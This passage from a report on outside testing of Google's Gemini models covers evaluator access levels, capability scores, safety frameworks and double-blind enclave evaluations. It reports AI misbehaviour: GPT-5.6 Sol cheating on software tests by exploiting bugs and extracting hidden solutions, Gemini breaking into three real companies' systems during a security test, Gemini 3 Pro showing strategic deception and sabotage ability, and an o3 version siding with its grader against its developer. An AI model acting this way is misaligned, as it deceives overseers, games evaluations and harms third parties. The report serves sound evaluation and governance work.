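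The time testers are given limits what they can do with every other kind of access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judged that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

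### Three access levels and where Ultra's testers stood

Charnock and colleagues divided access into three dimensions (the model, information about it, and time) and combined them into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) means black-box access with minimal information, AL2 means grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The researchers intended the levels to match the standards in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The last column of the table shows what Google reported about the outside groups that tested Ultra.

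| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds | Outside groups testing Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, several checkpoints, helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, output probabilities, filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Prompts and outputs, one checkpoint, some filters adjustable, some sampling settings |
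| Training data | Topics included and excluded, subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them | No access reported |
| Set-up of the product | System prompt, tools | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs agents | Not reported |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts | Advice from Google's experts; no sharing of results reported |
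| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data | Not reported |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days | "A number of weeks" |

Ultra's testers fell short of AL1 on access to the model. They had one checkpoint instead of several, and Google didn't mention a helpful-only version. They could adjust some sampling settings, which is a feature of AL2. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access, although it reveals nothing about the model's internals.

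The groups' level of access to information is uncertain, because Google may have told them things that it left out of its report. If Google shared only what it reported, this access was also below AL1. The groups would have known little more about Ultra's training data than any reader of the technical report, and they could not have told whether their results agreed with Google's.

The programme's strongest point was the time it gave testers. Twenty business days is four weeks, and the groups could have had nearly ten weeks. Even a month would have been longer than the testers of some leading models got in 2025.

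It would be unfair to blame Google for not meeting a standard that appeared two years later. The access levels are also partly a matter of judgment. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues had put it beyond grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public information about what companies provide. Casper helped write both papers and the study by Che and colleagues, so the case for deeper access has fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests.

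### When a success isn't clean

A single success shows an ability only if the model really did the task. A right answer to a four-option question may be a guess, and a model picking answers at random would get about 12 out of 50 right.

Models can also succeed by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, as eWeek's *METR Test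 Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported. METR had unusually good access, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, and still couldn't settle on a number. The cheating was also evidence of an ability, since finding bugs in a test environment takes some of the same skills as hacking.

Contamination matters less in a test of dangerous knowledge than in an exam, because an attacker can still use dangerous instructions that a model has memorised. But reciting them doesn't show that the model could work out new instructions, or that it gives an attacker anything a search engine wouldn't.

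Testers who know the solution may also give the model hints without meaning to, much as Google's prompt for its launch video told Gemini that the hand gestures were a game. Repeated attempts can mislead in a similar way. If a model solves a hacking challenge once in a hundred tries, the flag shows which try worked, so an attacker could also identify it. But if the model writes one correct laboratory procedure and 99 wrong ones, a novice couldn't pick out the correct one as an expert grader can.

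Fine-tuning is the best remedy for missed abilities, but it can also cause false alarms by teaching a model the skill it was meant to uncover. In Taylor's experiment, training on a single game of noughts and crosses brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they only had to copy the moves. Oak's score on the hacking tasks rose by about 35 points, much more than the 13 points it had been hiding. Testers can check for this by training a comparable model that they know isn't hiding any ability and seeing how much it improves.

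### Leaks, staff and independence

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients reveal more. A helpful-only version would be dangerous if it leaked, and a tester who works for several companies may carry ideas between them. Supervising testers takes staff time away from the model, and a long test can delay a release. The model may also change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version.

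Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised work on site. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also describe a system in which testers write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

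The strongest forms of access are harder to provide safely. Casper's group acknowledged that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of confidence that an audit of a whole company can provide, and judged that the top two are not yet feasible. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside tester had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

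Companies have since become more willing to give outside testers access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. That is more than Google reported giving the groups that tested Ultra.

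Deeper access can reduce testers' independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test. A tester using only the public API needs no permission to publish. Readers who want a better-informed report may therefore have to accept one that the company has approved.

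### When black-box tests are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access is enough for some questions. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a released chatbot gives customers wrong medical advice should test it as it is, with its filters on.

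Black-box tests can also be enough to show that a model isn't dangerous, if it is far enough from the danger threshold. Suppose a developer would worry about a model that succeeded at some task half the time, and testers see 300 failures and no successes. They can then estimate that the success rate under test conditions is 1% or less. For the true rate to be 50%, their methods would have to reach only a fiftieth of the model's ability. In the example from Che's study, the best prompts still reached about a fourteenth of the model's ability, even though the researchers had deliberately suppressed the knowledge.

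This argument is weaker for long tasks, where success can come suddenly. With less than 30 million tokens per attempt, AISI's testers could have repeated the 20-hour network attack any number of times without succeeding. The number of steps completed is a better guide, as with Google's self-proliferation tasks. A model that fails at the first step, even with several tools and large budgets, is probably a long way from completing the task.

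Knowledge of biology or chemistry is harder to test because the model may refuse questions it could answer, and testers need a helpful-only version or fine-tuning to find out. Google's verdict on Ultra suggests that its hacking ability was somewhat short of seriously dangerous, but without a published threshold or scores, outsiders can't work out how far short.

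## What later Gemini reports disclosed

Google first published thresholds for dangerous capabilities in May 2024, three months after it opened Ultra to the public. In later reports, it measured new models against those thresholds and gave many of the numbers that its table on Gemini 1.0 had left out. But it kept changing the tests, the tools and the thresholds, so few of the numbers are comparable across models.

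### The Frontier Safety Framework

The thresholds are part of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing its strongest models. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. An alert threshold is set well below each level so that Google knows when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

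The critical levels are descriptions in words. In *Gemini 2.5*, for example, one hacking level applied to any model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google's experts decide whether a model has reached a level, using test scores as evidence.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The areas of risk changed over time. Google had tested persuasion in 2023, but the framework described in its Gemini 2.5 report covered only CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive behaviour by the model. The September 2025 version added a critical level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Self-proliferation, which was also in the 2023 table, has no row of its own in the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro.

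### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5

Google compares Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly in words rather than numbers. Its experts saw the models' CBRN knowledge increase from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, and outside testers found a "marked increase" in hacking ability between 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

Google did report how often the models broke its rules on dangerous content when other Gemini models attacked them with prompts. The rate was 43.5% for 1.5 Pro and 24.3% for 2.5 Pro. The newer model therefore had more knowledge that could be misused, but these attacks succeeded less often against it.

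Google finally published counts for 2.5 Pro's hacking tests. One set of challenges came from the March 2024 paper Google had promised in its Gemini 1.0 report. A newer set, called key skills, tests abilities real attacks require, such as finding information about a target or staying hidden. Google rated challenges as easy if they suited a college student, medium for a graduate student and hard for an experienced professional.

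| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Change between the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, older challenges | 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium, 1 of 13 hard | – | Google retired them |
| Hacking, key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | More attempts allowed; web search added |
| Hacking, complete attacks | – | 0 of 13 | New test |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | Google tested an earlier version of 3 Pro |
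| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | One challenge fewer; earlier version of 3 Pro |

2.5 Pro also solved 7 of 8 easy and 14 of 28 medium challenges in the key-skills set. On five AI research tasks, its best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best solutions written by human experts. These scores were below Google's alert threshold, which the company had set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly double 2.5 Pro's result on two of these tasks and about the same on the rest.

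### Why the hacking scores are hard to compare

The number of hard challenges solved rose from 6 to 11 in five months. Much of that increase may be real, but Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and the number of attempts varied. It gave 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts at each key-skills challenge. For Gemini 3 Pro, the report gives a range of 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty.

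If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 3% chance per attempt, a model would solve a challenge 26% of the time in 10 attempts, 78% in 50, and almost always in 200. With more attempts, a model could solve more challenges without getting better. Gemini 3 Pro could also search the web, while Google had described 2.5 Pro's tools as a command line and Python. The counts alone can't separate these effects from a gain in skill, but success rates per attempt could.

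Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. This was the cautious choice, because in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a real ability is a worse error than crediting one the model lacks.

When Google retired the older set, it ended its longest series of results. It explained that the retired tests added little to the key-skills set. That is plausible for the easy and medium challenges, nearly all of which 2.5 Pro had solved, but less convincing for the hard ones, where 2.5 Pro had solved only 1 of 13 and later models had plenty of room to improve.

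Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical level because it scored 0 out of 13 on the replacement test, a set of simulated attacks with several stages each. The new test makes sense because the key-skills challenges cover single steps, and a model that can do each step may still fail to combine them. But the score doesn't show how far the model got in each attack. Google described the results as preliminary and hoped to publish more details later.

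The situational awareness scores have a similar problem. In one challenge, the model had to notice that it could change its own configuration to gain more tools, and 2.5 Pro did so in 42% of 50 attempts. Google credits 2.5 Pro with two of the 11 challenges in its summary, but the text reports no success on only eight, so the model succeeded at least once on the other three. Google must have required more than one success to count one of these challenges as solved. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 3 is too close to 2.5 Pro's to show progress, and Google considered the models similar.

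### The alerts that Google reported

| Model | Hacking alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Reached, under revised rules | Not reached, under revised rules |

Google concluded that none of these models had reached a critical level. After the first hacking alert, it planned to test more often and speed up work on its protections, because it thought a model might reach the critical level within months. The hacking alert was still active for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to an extract from its model card archived by ConductAtlas.

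The CBRN column is more puzzling. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer before it answers. At first, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons, but it later decided that the model had not. Three months after that card, Gemini 3 Pro did not even trigger the alert.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on another, about troubleshooting failed virology experiments, so it was not obviously weaker in biology. Between the two models, however, Google had changed the definition of the critical level. Under the old definition, a model reached the level if it could significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific procedures, and so greatly increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Under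 the new one, the help must add to the expected harm "at severe scale" in specified scenarios.

Google called the new version better calibrated to real-world harm. This is reasonable, because a model may know a lot and still add little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would find. But outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert. Whenever a developer changes its rules, it could settle this question by applying both the old and new rules to the same model.

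### Better evidence on persuasion and weapons

The manipulation study on Gemini 3 Pro includes much of what the "mixed" verdict of 2023 lacked. Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a model that had instructions to change their view on a topic and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much their opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

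On most measures, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro changed people's minds or behaviour more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models, though a study of this size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. In separate tests, 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

For CBRN weapons, Google moved further away from exam-style questions. It had no open-ended chemistry tests of its own for 2.5 Pro and relied on outside testers in that area. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts tried to get useful help in all four areas and compared the answers with what they could find online. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did practical laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The trial used 2.5 Pro,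 so it is indirect evidence about 3 Pro, but unlike a quiz score, it measures what people can do with a model's help.

### What Google disclosed about outside testers

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named in the report | None | None | None, apart from Panoplia Laboratories |
| Access | Black-box; some filters adjustable | Black-box; filters could be turned down or off | Not described |
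| Time | "A number of weeks" | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| Version tested | December 2023 checkpoint | Preview 05-06 | Similar, earlier version |
| Findings | None published | Short summaries | Short summaries |
| Main safety results published | About two months after Pro's launch, around the time of Ultra's | About three months after launch | With the release |

The later reports improved most in disclosing what outside testers found. Outside testers of 2.5 Pro posed as attackers planning a chemical or biological attack, and other experts graded whether the resulting plans would work. They found the model's advice often accurate but too general to act on. For societal risks, Google described what the testers examined but not what they found.

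According to Google's summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances and was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models. Other outside testers rated its potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. Google's own experts accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and situational awareness.

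The reports became less informative about access. For 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that it paid the testers and that they handed over their raw data as well as their conclusions. Its sections on outside testing of 3 Pro give no comparable details.

The version of 2.5 Pro that outsiders tested was labelled Preview 05-06, which appears to be a date, 6 May 2025. If so, the tests that Google summarised began after the public had started using 2.5 Pro in late March, whereas outside groups had worked on Ultra before Google released it. Google did not give its smaller Flash models to outside testers, because it reserved the programme for its most capable models.

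According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google gave a moderate level of detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological and chemical tests. Anthropic gave a high level of detail for Claude 4 Opus, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported no such tests for its R1 model.

### The dispute over the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card or any other safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of public commitments Google had made at a meeting with the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

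Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version was available to everyone. By then it had published a six-page model card, but Fortune reported that at least one expert on AI governance called the card's safety information "meager". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, describes the company's policy as publishing one technical report for each model family, after general availability. The fuller report came out in June.

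Google's answer depends on treating a preview as something less than a release. That distinction matters to customers deciding whether to build on the model, since a preview may still change, but it doesn't help much with safety, because people can misuse a preview too. The critics had the better argument about timing, and Google seems to have changed its practice. A review on the blog thezvi noted that Gemini 3's model card and safety results came out with the model.

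### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of the next generation on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on the model's safety, followed on 13 October.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with a single short table for Gemini 1.0. It has separate sections on outside tests for CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation, and another on whether the model recognised CBRN tests as tests or deliberately underperformed. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though the model was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

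Google assessed Argon against "tracked" capability levels as well as critical ones. Both kinds appear in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. This is another change to allow for when comparing Argon with Gemini 3 Pro. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a newer model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities.

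### The break-ins during a test in May 2026

On 18 September 2026, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, had run the test. In one run, Gemini tried passwords until it got in. In two others, it found and used login details left in public code repositories.

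Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) also gave Irregular's explanation that the targets were supposed to belong to an invented company, but its name matched a real internet domain. Some test environments also accidentally had internet access, so models could mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew and had changed the testing procedures with its partner. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, and the companies suffered no damage. Google also said the behaviour was not misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Kerns (2026) added in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information.

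The public learned of the incident about four months after it happened. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google in its headline for keeping quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents that summer, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) described Google as one of the few AI labs that had not yet done so.

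### What the later results mean for the 2023 verdicts

Gemini 3 Pro differs too much from Ultra for its 11 hard challenges to show that Google underestimated Ultra. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasoned at length before answering, was trained to use tools, and could take in more than a million tokens, about 30 times as many as Ultra. Google's model comparison doesn't list reasoning before answering or tool support for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came after Ultra.

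The later models' failures reveal more about Ultra than their successes do, because a weaker predecessor would probably have failed the same tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of the 13 hard challenges in the older hacking set in 2025, so Google was probably right that Ultra struggled with attacks that required long exploration and planning. The same reasoning supports the conclusion about situational awareness, since 2.5 Pro still failed most of the challenges that tested it.

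This reasoning is weaker for CBRN weapons, because the risk also depends on what a model refuses to answer. Gemini 3 Pro's limited usefulness to attackers suggests that Ultra had too little knowledge to help them much. But an older model with less knowledge may still reveal more of it, as the rates of dangerous content for 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro suggest.

The later results are little help in estimating how persuasive Ultra was. Google detected no difference in persuasiveness between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, so persuasiveness may not rise steadily with a model's general ability. Ultra could have been nearly as persuasive as its successors, or much less so. The direct way to find out would be to repeat the newer study with Ultra, which only Google could now arrange.

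## The 2026 double-blind test and the rules on evaluators' access

Everyone who tested Pro or Ultra in 2023 had to send their questions to Google. The alternative was for Google to hand over the weights, which the leading AI companies had refused to give even the UK government. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a method that avoids both. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the method double-blind because it hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google.

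Google had four partners. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes privacy software, and MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit launched in January 2026, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

### A computer that its owner can't read

In ordinary cloud computing, the company that owns a machine can read whatever its customers process on it. It could also run a different program from the one a customer requested and send back false results. A secure enclave is a computer with special chips that guard against both. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the trial, explains how it works.

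The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip can sign messages with this key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only encrypted data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

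The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. A customer can therefore check which program will handle the data before sending any. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still defeat these protections by working together, and so could anyone who obtained the chip's secrets.

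An enclave on its own protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test, the two parties also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs only who is richer, and deletes everything. Each would check the program's hash and then send in a balance.

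A model and a set of questions can take the place of the two balances, but here some of the code is secret too. Google doesn't want to reveal exactly how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only operations on an agreed list. The list allows adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks this, so the evaluator knows that the hidden lines can't send its questions out.

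### How each side checks the enclave

The software in an enclave has several layers, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. Each layer computes the hash of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the full set of hashes in an attestation report. Before sending any data, each side makes three checks:

- The signature on the report must trace back to the chip manufacturer's certificates.
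- The report must contain a random number that the checking party has just supplied. Otherwise someone could reuse an old report from an honest machine.
- Every hash must match the software that the party expects.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each party uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so its data can go only to the enclave it has just checked.

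A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. Ideally, all the software above the firmware has public source code, and anyone who compiles it gets the same file with the same hash. AVERI wouldn't have to compile the code itself, because one honest outsider who published a mismatch would expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is secret, so both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

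### The steps of a test

With OpenMined's software, PySyft, a test has seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and its own code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version for the other to practise on.
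5. Each side uploads its real code and its model or questions.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only permitted operations, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The agreement about the results matters because a model's answer often repeats the question, so Google could work out much of the test if it received the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google received neither the prompts nor the responses in the trial.

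### The trial and its results

The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. They ran it on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics card. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

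AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to their prompts. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test. But nobody published a score for Flash-Lite or the number of prompts, so the public learned nothing from the trial about how safe the model is.

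The partners had already tried part of the method. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an enclave with GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The computation took just over a minute, but the model and data were public, so neither side had anything to keep secret. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, also describes a prototype for running benchmarks in enclaves.

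Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%. They took this figure from NVIDIA's measurements of the H100 and did not measure it in the trial. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle. AVERI took no payment for its work. It refuses money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The H100 in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such cards. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of machines linked by encrypted connections.

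### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The trial fell short of the design in several ways. The partners judged that running Flash-Lite using only open-source operations would take too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code remained. Nobody could inspect all of that code or restrict it to the agreed list, and AVERI knew and accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but Google's private signing keys go into each build, so outsiders can't reproduce the file and confirm its hash. AVERI also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

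Google Cloud supplied the machine as well. The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude against a customer, but here the cloud company also owned the model being tested. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a little too strong. Google would probably have had to subvert its own security to see them, which would be a big risk for a company that sells cloud services.

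The trial made accidental leaks, a more ordinary danger, much less likely. With an API, an evaluator's questions can be logged and later end up in training data by accident. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud. Testing Gemini there would reduce the need to trust Google, but Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's machines.

### Which problems of 2023 the method solves

In a double-blind test, an independent group can keep the questions and grade the answers. Google did both itself with Natural2Code, its private programming test. The independent group can also reuse the questions on the next model, which would be risky if they had passed through a developer's API.

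The method would also help governments. With an enclave, the UK's institute could ask about dangerous viruses instead of harmless substitutes, if it accepted that it would still have to trust Google to some extent. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government bodies.

Mistakes in grading are harder to find, however, when only AVERI can read the answers. Anyone can check the Carnegie Mellon team's scoring of Pro against its published answers, but neither Google nor the public can check AVERI's grading. A second evaluator could regrade a sample if AVERI trusted it with the questions.

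Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could make hacking tests safer. They write that if a model altered its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That seems optimistic, because the enclave computes the hashes as the software loads, and they themselves warn that someone who could log in later might change the code. Blocking outbound connections would be simpler, and might have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's test of Gemini in May 2026.

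### Which problems it leaves

An enclave doesn't let an evaluator confirm that it is testing the right model. AVERI could not inspect the weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights matched those in Google's public service. Google could publish a hash of the tested weights. This would reveal nothing useful about them but would let a later evaluator confirm that it had the same version. Schnabl and colleagues' design goes further and lets users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model.

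Test results can differ considerably between versions of a model. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research compared saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo Research argues that some bad behaviour may appear partway through training and be hidden by the end, and wants outsiders to also examine intermediate versions and training data.

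AVERI's test also had little to do with elicitation. AILuminate measures whether a model gives harmful answers, so a refusal counts as a good result, even if the model could have answered. Trask and colleagues don't mention a version of the model without refusals or say whether Google's safety filters were on.

In the trial, the evaluators sent prompts and received answers, which is black-box access. An evaluator's code could in principle read activations or fine-tune the model inside the enclave, but the model's owner would have to approve it. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, the problem Apollo Research described.

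### What the rules require

The enclave makes it safer for developers to give access, but doesn't require them to give any. The table lists the main rules and proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing body and the successor to the American AI Safety Institute.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Access | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, including Google | Adequate access, information and time for independent evaluators | Regulators may find a breach of the AI Act |
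| AEF-1 | Nobody by law | Minimum conditions for outside tests | The test doesn't meet the standard |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Nobody; it is a proposal | Deep, secure access to non-public information | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | Independent audits every year | Breach of state law |
| CAISI agreement | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models before and after release | Voluntary; no penalty announced |
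| Federal evaluation framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the strongest of these for outside evaluators. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is near the low end of the estimates for Ultra. A company that signed the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

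The Code does not settle how much access is appropriate for a given test, which the access levels AL1 to AL3 were meant to clarify. It also lets the company choose its evaluators, so a group that Google turns away has no right to be admitted. By contrast, under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

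AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside tests. A developer that rejects the conditions can't advertise the result as meeting the standard, which gives evaluators some leverage in negotiations, but only with companies that want outside approval.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding proposal from January 2026, is more ambitious. It sets out four levels for auditing a whole company, from a time-limited audit (AAL-1) to continuous checks that could withstand deception (AAL-4). According to RockCyber, it recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By that standard, the double-blind trial was only a small part of an audit, because it tested how one model answered a few kinds of prompts.

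AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that AI companies could pay for such audits through a common fund, or that a company could pay for its own audit but not choose the auditor. Otherwise, auditors might lower their standards to win clients, a problem he compares to one in financial auditing.

### US law and government agreements

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require the largest frontier developers to commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. Google's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold. But the audits check compliance, so an auditor might confirm that Google follows its own safety procedures without testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. AVERI, which supported the bill, has pointed out that rules like this one require security and privacy in audits but include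 little detail on how to achieve them.

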